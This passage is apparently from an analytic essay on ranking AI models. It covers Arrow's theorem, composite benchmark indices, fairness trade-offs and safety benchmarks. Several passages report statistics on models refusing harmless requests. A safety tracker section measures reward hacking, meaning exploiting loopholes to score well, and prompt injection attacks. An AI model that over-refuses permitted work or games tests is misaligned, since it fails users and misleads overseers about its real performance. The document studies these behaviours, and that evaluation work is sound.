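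*On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha 2015) accepts most of this argument but not its conclusion. Arrow's other three conditions can still be incompatible when some combinations of rankings are impossible, so Morreau would have to show that an acceptable rule exists. John Weymark had shown Okasha that one does exist in a special case with two criteria, one of them rigid, and no ties. Even in that case, any three theories include at least one pair whose order a single criterion decides.

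With benchmarks, researchers can check which combinations of rankings actually occur. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that prevent cycles, provided that the number of metrics is odd in the first two:

- Single-peaked rankings: it is possible to line up the models so that each metric has one favourite, and models do worse on that metric the further they are from the favourite in either direction.
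- Group-separable rankings: in any set of three or more models, some group comes either wholly above or wholly below the rest on each metric.
- Nearly identical rankings: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The subject Human Aging is an example of the first pattern. Of three models, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The models can be placed in order, with the older GPT-4 in the middle, so that each metric ranks them lower the further they are in either direction from its top-ranked model. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two metrics out of three, so it wins overall although it was neither the most accurate nor the fastest.

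Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on all 57 subjects, which makes 198,702 cases. Majority voting gave a transitive ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed only in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allowed. With three metrics at a time, the result depended on the mixture:

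| Metrics combined | Cases with a transitive ranking |
|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

In the middle row, the two versions of accuracy usually agree, so they form a majority against time or length on most pairs, and the combined ranking is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. Someone who adds a second accuracy metric has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that speed will hardly count.

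The last row is more relevant to a buyer who cares about several qualities. Majority voting usually worked there too, but it failed in almost one case in five. Gordienko and colleagues also drew new samples from the exam questions to test whether the successful rankings depended on the particular questions used. On average, the same model won in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

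### Using scores instead of ranks

GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on Formal Logic by majority vote because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were 0.17 bytes shorter. Its accuracy was 25 percentage points lower, but majority voting ignores the size of a difference. Okasha's preferred way out of Arrow's theorem is to use the sizes of the differences. He takes the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that versions of the four conditions are compatible if the rule uses numbers instead of ranks and the numbers for different voters are to some extent comparable. Measuring each criterion more finely is not enough without a way to compare a gain on one with a loss on another.

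A weighted average is the most familiar rule of this kind. Suppose system A scores 0.90 for capability and 0.60 for safety, while system B scores 0.75 and 0.80. If capability has a weight of w and safety has the remaining 1 − w, their totals are

A = 0.90w + 0.60(1 − w)

B = 0.75w + 0.80(1 − w)

A is 0.15 ahead on capability and 0.20 behind on safety. If capability has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A comes first only when 0.15w is greater than 0.20(1 − w), which means w must be above 0.20/0.35, or about 0.571. A company that gives capability a weight of 0.6 will choose A, by 0.78 to 0.77, while one that weighs the two equally will choose B, by 0.775 to 0.75.

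These weights mean little unless we also know the scales. Suppose every system scores at least 0.5 on the safety test, so the designers rescale the range 0.5–1 to 0–1. A's safety score becomes 0.20 and B's becomes 0.60, which doubles B's lead on safety. A now ranks first only if capability's weight is above 0.40/0.55, or about 0.727. The first company still gives capability a weight of 0.6, but its ranking now puts B first, by 0.69 to 0.62.

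The company can avoid part of this problem by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, so that only ratios matter. A's capability score is 20% higher than B's and B's safety score is 33% higher than A's, so A leads if capability's weight is above about 0.612. Doubling every safety score would not change that threshold. This fits a result Okasha cites, that criteria can escape Arrow's theorem if each has its own scale with a natural zero and no negative scores. But stretching the safety scale from 0.5–1 to 0–1 moves its zero. B's safety score becomes three times A's, and A then leads only if capability's weight is above 0.858.

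Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists often have such rich information. A statistician can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but the theory that genes are made of DNA has no parameters to count. Even precise measures can rest on convention, since statisticians often measure fit by adding the squares of the errors but could add the fourth powers instead. Okasha replies that he claimed only that the escape works in some cases.

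AI evaluators have an advantage over most scientists because nearly every benchmark produces a number, but they still have to compare the numbers. Capability and safety scores that both run from 0 to 1 are easy to add, but the shared range does not show that a tenth of a point on one is worth a tenth of a point on the other. Okasha also accepts that solving Arrow's problem by making scores comparable brings back Kuhn's. A weighted average of comparable scores meets the restated conditions with any positive weights, so the conditions do not determine which weights to use.

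Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes using grades, which fall between ranks and scores. Scientists would grade each theory on each criterion as, for example, "Very Good" or "Fair". These grades have an order, but averaging them makes no sense. Boyer-Kassem recommends Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median. If the grades for two theories stay the same, adding a third cannot reverse their order, so the rule avoids what happened with Llama-2.

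Boyer-Kassem's own example shows that the weights still matter. An astronomer in about 1600 might grade the two theories like this:

| | Accuracy | Consistency with accepted physics | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both theories have a median of "Good", and Ptolemy's wins the tie-break because its other grades are closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus's theory wins. The grades also raise the problem of comparison again, because "Good" has to mean as much for accuracy as for simplicity. Someone using this method for A and B would have to decide whether a safety score of 0.60 is "Good" or only "Fair".

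### Two composite indices

Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares AI models, uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
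| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Equal weighting is still a choice, because it treats coding as exactly as important as science. Raschka reports that on version 5.0, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on the general tests, for a total of 26.0. A firm that wants help with office work has more reason to look at the knowledge work score, and a physics laboratory at the science score.

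The tests contain further weights. In AA-Omniscience, accuracy counts for 10% of the combined score and avoiding hallucination for 5%, so a model gains as much from a ten-point rise in accuracy as from a twenty-point drop in its hallucination rate. A newspaper that much prefers no answer to a false one might reverse those weights.

The index also contains a real example of the rescaling problem. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long business projects, produces an Elo rating, a number based on head-to-head comparisons that has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from it, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 200 Elo points becomes 0.1, which adds 1.5 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead could add 3 points, although the official weight would still be 15%. A fixed range keeps scores more stable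 over time, but Artificial Analysis may update it as models improve.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In its August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 in September, but on a later version, so their lower scores do not show that they were weaker than Opus 5.

A new version of the Intelligence Index can also change the ranking. On version 3.0, Aigazine reported 73 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the leading models had largely mastered, and Opus 4.5 then led 49 to 48. A one-point lead is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was better, but two people who had agreed to use the index would also have needed to agree on a version.

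Epoch AI does not set weights by hand for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that relates a model's score on a benchmark to its capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large table of scores. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different exams. Models tested on the same two benchmarks help show which is harder. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Google DeepMind, which also develops AI models, funded the paper behind the index, but that the index is an independent Epoch AI product.

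The slopes matter because equal percentages on different benchmarks can mean different things, and a plain average doesn't adjust for this. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so a model with those two scores has done equally well on both.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is a harmless choice of scale. Its choice of benchmarks matters more. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and still difficult for current models, and it leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It also says adding new models and results can slightly change other models' values,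 so two nearly level models might swap places, as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 did.

Estimating the weights statistically gives designers one less chance to favour the abilities they think important. But the weights then reflect how well each test separates models on a single scale of capability, which may differ from how much the test matters to a user. If a hospital cares about an ability that has little to do with the others, a test of it will tend to have a shallow slope and little influence on the index. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's makers described a plan to let people who disagree with the choice of benchmarks select their own subset.

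### Ranking without weights

People who cannot agree on weights can still agree on how to rank some pairs of systems. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a third system, C, scores 0.85 for capability and 0.55 for safety. A scores higher on both, so it dominates C, and no positive weights can put C ahead. Stretching the safety scale doesn't change this, because A's safety score stays higher. There is no dominance between B and either A or C.

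The result is a partial ranking that puts A above C but doesn't rank B against either. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't rank every pair. Agreeing roughly on weights can settle some of the remaining comparisons. For example, if everyone thinks capability should get at most half the weight on the original scales, B ranks first.

Dominance becomes less common as the list of criteria grows. If two models were equally likely to win each of nine tests, and the results were independent, one of them would win all nine only once in 256 comparisons. Real benchmark results are correlated, so dominance is more common than that, but a long list will still leave many pairs unranked.

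Gordienko and colleagues suggest another way to narrow the choice of models when majority voting gives no full ranking. They first look for a model that beats every other model. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 of them and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the original set of models. Choosing from a shortlist depends on the user's priorities. For instance, they recommend the most accurate model in the group if accuracy matters most.

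Whether a partial ranking is good enough depends on the decision. Boyer-Kassem notes that a teacher can teach two rival theories and a funder can divide a budget between them, but a scientist deciding which one to work on has to choose. Similarly, a firm can license both A and B for a trial, but a public agency awarding a single contract cannot leave them unranked.

Dominance does not require weights, but it depends on which criteria are listed. If C costs a tenth as much to run as A, adding cost to the list means A no longer dominates C. If someone removes safety from the original list, A dominates both of the others. Leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Splitting a criterion can also change which systems dominate. If capability is an average of coding and science, and C is better than A at coding, A no longer dominates C once the two are listed separately.

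Stegenga raises a related problem with treating criteria as voters. Elections have a principled way to determine who can vote, but philosophers have never agreed on which criteria should count in choosing a theory. Helen Longino's list, for example, includes applicability to human needs, which is not among Kuhn's five. Stegenga adds that this disagreement may not matter for Arrow's theorem, because the theorem raises the same difficulty for any reasonable list. It matters a great deal for dominance, because adding one criterion can change which systems are dominated.

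The Intelligence Index consists mainly of tests in English, and Artificial Analysis measures performance in other languages separately. One model could beat another on all nine tests and still be worse in Swahili, so a business in Kenya would have good reason to add a Swahili test.

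## Comparing systems on safety

People who disagree about what makes an AI system good at its job might still agree about safety. A novelist and an accountant want different things from a chatbot, but neither wants it to help someone make nerve gas. If both judge safety by counting harmful answers, both will prefer the system that gives fewer.

### What "fewer harms" leaves open

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard on this kind of agreement. For the leaderboard, which it retired in January 2025, the company chose 1,000 prompts about harms that nearly all model providers would want to guard against. It explained that definitions of harm otherwise depend on what a product is for and are likely to differ between companies. Such a test can show which system better resists the requests that nearly all providers want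 to guard against, but it leaves out disputed harms.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, had long experience of measuring computing speed before it turned to safety. In IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety*, its leaders call safety "inherently subjective, contextual, and contested" and say that no single metric satisfies everyone for every use. People who want fewer harms still have to decide:

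- which harms count
- whose harms count
- how to weigh a rare, severe harm against a frequent, mild one
- what level of harm is acceptable

The choice of which harms to measure can change which system ranks first. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the system reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on reward hacking, so Argon came eighth at best. A firm therefore has reason to choose Argon if its system reads strangers' emails, or Astra if it wants software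 written without shortcuts.

Test designers also decide whose harms count, sometimes just by writing in their own language. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, acknowledges that the benchmark's standard follows US cultural norms. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a newer collection in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other languages, and warns that a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa. The published material includes no results for individual models, so it doesn't yet show whether models rank differently in different languages.

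Weighing severity against frequency is also difficult. Suppose one chatbot gives 40 insulting answers to 12,000 test prompts, while another gives ten harmful answers, five of which explain how to make a weapon. The second has the lower rate of harmful answers, but many people would consider it more dangerous. Scale AI's old leaderboard avoided this problem by ranking models only by answers in its "high harm" category, but somebody still had to decide where high harm begins.

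The acceptable rate of unsafe responses depends on the harm and on how many people use the system. AILuminate's top grade requires that at most 0.1% of responses break its rules. A popular service that received a million prompts like the benchmark's each day could meet this standard and still give 1,000 rule-breaking responses daily. That might be tolerable if the responses were insults, but hardly if they were instructions for making weapons.

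### Two incompatible kinds of fairness

People who agree that a system should treat two groups fairly may still disagree about how to measure fairness. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

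Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible, and that one largely explains the other. Her argument uses four quantities, calculated separately for each group:

- Base rate (p): the share of people who reoffend.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
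- False negative rate (FNR): the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

Northpointe wanted equal PPVs, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. ProPublica compared the two error rates, and Chouldechova calls equality in both of them error rate balance. The four quantities are related by

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The people whom the tool correctly rates high-risk make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. For each of them, (1−PPV)/PPV people are mistakenly rated high-risk. The FPR is the number of these mistaken ratings divided by the number of people who do not reoffend.

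Suppose the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in another, and that the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Mistaken high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

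The formula gives the same rates, since 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 is 0.20 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 is 0.05. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people in the first group who do not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one as those in the second.

Suppose a second tool has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. It makes only 25 mistaken high-risk ratings in the first group, so its PPV there is 400/425, or about 94%, while its PPV in the second group is still 80%. Its error rates are equal, but a judge who treated all high-risk ratings alike would overlook a real difference between the groups.

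In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the formula implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. The base rates may be misleading, because such data usually record arrests, and police may watch one group more closely than another.

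Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability, such as 0.3 or 0.7. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
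- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

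x = p/(1−p) × (1−y)

If the two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the three conditions approximately requires being close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies to scores from human judges as well as software.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to relax, and agreeing that a system should be fair doesn't determine this. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about false positives, while a judge who sees only the rating has reason to want it to mean the same for everyone. They could agree on every number for two tools and still prefer different tools. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

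Facts about how people use the ratings can narrow the disagreement. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools are used to offer people help instead of punishing them. A false positive then does much less harm to the person, and people who disagreed about sentencing might agree to focus on false negatives.

A more accurate tool can also satisfy both sides better. If the first tool's PPV rose to 0.95 in both groups and its FNR stayed the same, the false positive rates would fall to about 4.2% and 1.1%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about three, and a high-risk rating would still mean the same thing in both groups. The impossibility results show that people cannot have everything they want from a fair system, but they can still agree that some systems are worse than others.

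### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. Safety testers therefore often measure both harmful compliance, which means answering a request the system should refuse, and over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless one.

Scale AI's *Fortress* measures both harmful answers and needless refusals. The benchmark contains more than 1,000 expert-written prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, and pairs each with a similar but harmless prompt. Its leaderboard ranks models only by how much harmful information they give, so needless refusals carry no weight in the ranking. A model that refused everything would presumably come first, although readers could still see its over-refusal score, which the leaderboard shows in brackets.

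*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The refusal rate for harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models almost never complied with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B, for example, complied with 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones.

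If models differed only in caution, the more cautious ones would refuse more of everything and the correlation would be strongly negative. The result suggests that models also differ in how well they distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Making a single model more cautious may still replace one kind of mistake with the other, as moving the clinic's threshold did. But people who weigh the two mistakes differently can agree to reject any model that another one dominates.

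Calculating either error rate requires first sorting the requests into harmful and harmless, which is difficult when the same answer could help a chemist or a poisoner. DualChem is a benchmark of 600 such chemistry questions, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the leading models tested, about 30 in all, often judged a question's danger differently from experts, and usually answered even after recognising that the question could have a harmful use.

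The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern. The lack of this pattern looks like a fault on any reasonable view of the trade-off. It is less clear what a model should do when both are high. A university laboratory and a counter-terrorism agency might agree on the facts about such a question but disagree about whether the model should have refused it.

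### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate is meant to give buyers and policymakers a simple grade. Its official test uses 12,000 private prompts in English, covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A group of AI models judges whether each response breaks the written rules, and the tested system's score is the percentage of responses that break them. All violations count equally towards the overall grade, but AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, so a buyer can check the hazards that worry her most.

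Apart from the top grade, the grades depend on a comparison with a reference. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with relatively open weights (their internal parameters are available to download) and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score is the worse of their two scores. If they break the rules in 0.6% and 1.0% of responses, the reference is 1.0%. The table shows the grade boundaries for that reference, and for one of 0.4%:

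| Grade | Rule | Reference at 1.0% | Reference at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.2% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference | 0.5–1.5% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 1.5–3% | 0.6–1.2% |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | 3% or more | 1.2% or more |

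A system with 0.5% violations would get "Very Good" against the first reference but only "Good" against the second. Changing the reference would not reorder the systems' overall scores, because AILuminate divides them all by the same number.

The reference shows what developers of small, open systems can already achieve, and MLCommons expects it to improve over time. But it doesn't establish what the public should accept. It guarantees that at least two such systems get "Good" or better, so even if every accessible system were dangerous, the least dangerous would still get "Good". MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

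The judging models also make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues designed them mainly to avoid passing harmful responses, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. Accepting that trade-off is one way of handling inductive risk. The same bias affects the reference score, but this reduces its effect on the grades only to the extent that the models wrongly flag responses from both systems at similar rates. The remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade.

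### The model or the product?

In MLCommons' results, Mistral Large gets "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter that checks its output. The smaller Ministral 8B improves by the same amount. As the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes, the benchmark can test either a bare model or a complete system with its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that results from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. (It gives the filtered Mistral Large "very good", one grade higher than MLCommons' own table. MLCommons corrects results when problems arise, which may explain the difference.)

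Someone who uses a chatbot through a company's website wants to know how the whole product behaves. The bare model matters more to a firm that plans to download it and run it without the developer's filters, or to a government that fears criminals will remove the safeguards. A model that can explain how to make a weapon but usually refuses may look safe to the website's user and dangerous to the government, and both could be right. MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to sell the system with the same weights, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested, so the grade is more useful to the website's user than to the firm or the government.

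Testers also have to decide how hard to attack the safeguards. AILuminate's ordinary test assumes a user with little or moderate knowledge. MLCommons has also published a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a system performs when users try to get round its safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system's score fell, some by a full grade or more.

A system whose safety falls less under attack isn't always safer. Suppose attacks raise one system's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 5% and another's from 20% to 22%. The second system's rate rises less, but the first gives fewer harmful answers both with and without an attack.

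### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks mostly reward more capable models. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, calculated from a set of ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale, then found the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they checked how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score:

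| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting human-written attacks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

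Higher scores mean safer behaviour in all six rows of the table. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In the last two rows, safety scores tended to fall as capability rose, because the more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to know more that could help someone make a weapon.

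Two metrics for the same quality can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One measure of calibration compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. Among the chat models, this measure had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and it had a correlation of 95.5%.

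To see how they can disagree, suppose model P is always 99% sure and right 90% of the time, while model Q is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term that depends on accuracy:

P: (0.99 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 0.098

Q: (0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240

P has the better (lower) Brier score because it is more accurate. But P is overconfident, while Q is perfectly calibrated. Someone who needs to know when to check an answer has reason to use calibration error instead.

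A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters more when somebody combines the test with capability scores, because capability then counts twice and safety gets less weight than it appears to. It also matters to a funder who wants to support safety work that would not happen anyway. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since it could measure something irrelevant.

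The models in that study are now old, and some were very small, so the exact correlations may have changed. Later work supports the general concern without showing that all safety tests measure capability. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy scores on the bias test BBQ ranked models much as reasoning tests did. Eriksson and colleagues treat safetywashing as another reason to question whether current benchmarks are valid. But Stanford HAI describes a comparison of 11 older models in which GPT-4 led on accuracy and robustness, while the much weaker Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output.

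Stanford HAI found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of five safety benchmarks. These scores are so close that they may no longer show meaningful differences between leading models. People can agree to use HELM Safety and still learn little about which of those models is safer.

### Danger levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers also set thresholds for dangerous abilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these levels, lists finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help as one example of a Critical ability.

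Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons when it assesses models such as Claude Opus 5.5, also released that September. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Both depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, whereas OpenAI's example depends on what a model can do by itself.

Astra's label therefore doesn't show whether it is more or less dangerous than Opus 5.5. "Critical" in cybersecurity and CB-2 describe different dangers, and no common scale ranks them. Even for the same danger, two companies could use different tests, require different amounts of evidence, or disagree about how much help is "significant". A cautious company might also apply a label because it can't rule out an ability, while a less cautious one waits for proof, so the less cautious company's model would have the milder label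 even if the two models were equally capable.

The labels also describe what a model could do before the company adds safeguards, so a model at a high level with strong safeguards may be safer to use than one at a lower level with weak safeguards. To compare the two models, an evaluator would need to give both the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, and report the results with and without safeguards.

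Company ratings don't provide this comparison either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, with OpenAI ahead in risk assessment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades also cover governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely individual models behave. A company with excellent procedures could still release a model that is easier to misuse than a rival's.

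## What agreement on a metric achieves in practice

OpenAI's and Anthropic's danger levels are hard to compare because they do not come from a shared test. In other parts of AI, rivals have used the same tests since the late 1980s, so there is a record of what happens after people agree on a metric. The record in image classification gives good support to the claim that shared metrics settle which system is better. The record for language models is more mixed, partly because developers can prepare their models for a test in ways that outsiders cannot see.

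### The common task framework

In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers made many similarly ambitious promises and fell far short of them. DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, eventually had to ask whether anyone was making progress.

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern benchmarks to the common task framework, which DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. Each task was a concrete problem with public data for building systems, and evaluators scored the systems on data the builders had not seen. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of these principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and had mailed his data to other researchers.

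Under this arrangement, a researcher who doubted a rival's method could build her own system from the same data and see which made fewer errors, rather than rely on the rival's demonstration, which might use flattering examples. Biologists have run a similar contest, CASP, since 1994, in which competitors predict protein structures. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for models that did far better in CASP than all previous methods. A biologist could accept that result without an opinion about machine learning.

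A shared test can also show that nobody is succeeding. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used interviews with more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. If only one group had reported these results, critics might have blamed its methods.

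The people in these contests largely agreed on what they wanted before they agreed on a metric. Biologists of every school want a predicted structure to match the real one.

### Lower scores in the same order

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defends them in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts nearly all the criticisms of them, including that they narrow research, encourage gaming and reproduce social biases. He adds that machine-learning researchers ignored statisticians' advice to keep test data locked away, and instead put it online and tuned their models against it for years. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in only ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers, yet it still ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models,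 and that the scores themselves do not carry over to other data.

The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop was roughly equal to five years of progress.

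The usual explanation would be that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images in particular. But then the later, more accurate models, which had benefited from more tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On ImageNet the pattern was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model with 80% on the old images would get about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to about 11. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidates, the old scores came back almost exactly.

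A few models did change places. The first fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their original scores of 82.9% and 82.5% were too close to separate reliably. Lower down, AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was 64th both times. The scores changed much more than the order. The model that had been first scored 72.2% on the new images, which is lower than the 74.2% that the 43rd-ranked model had scored on the old ones. Comparing scores from different versions of the test could therefore have put the models in badly the wrong order.

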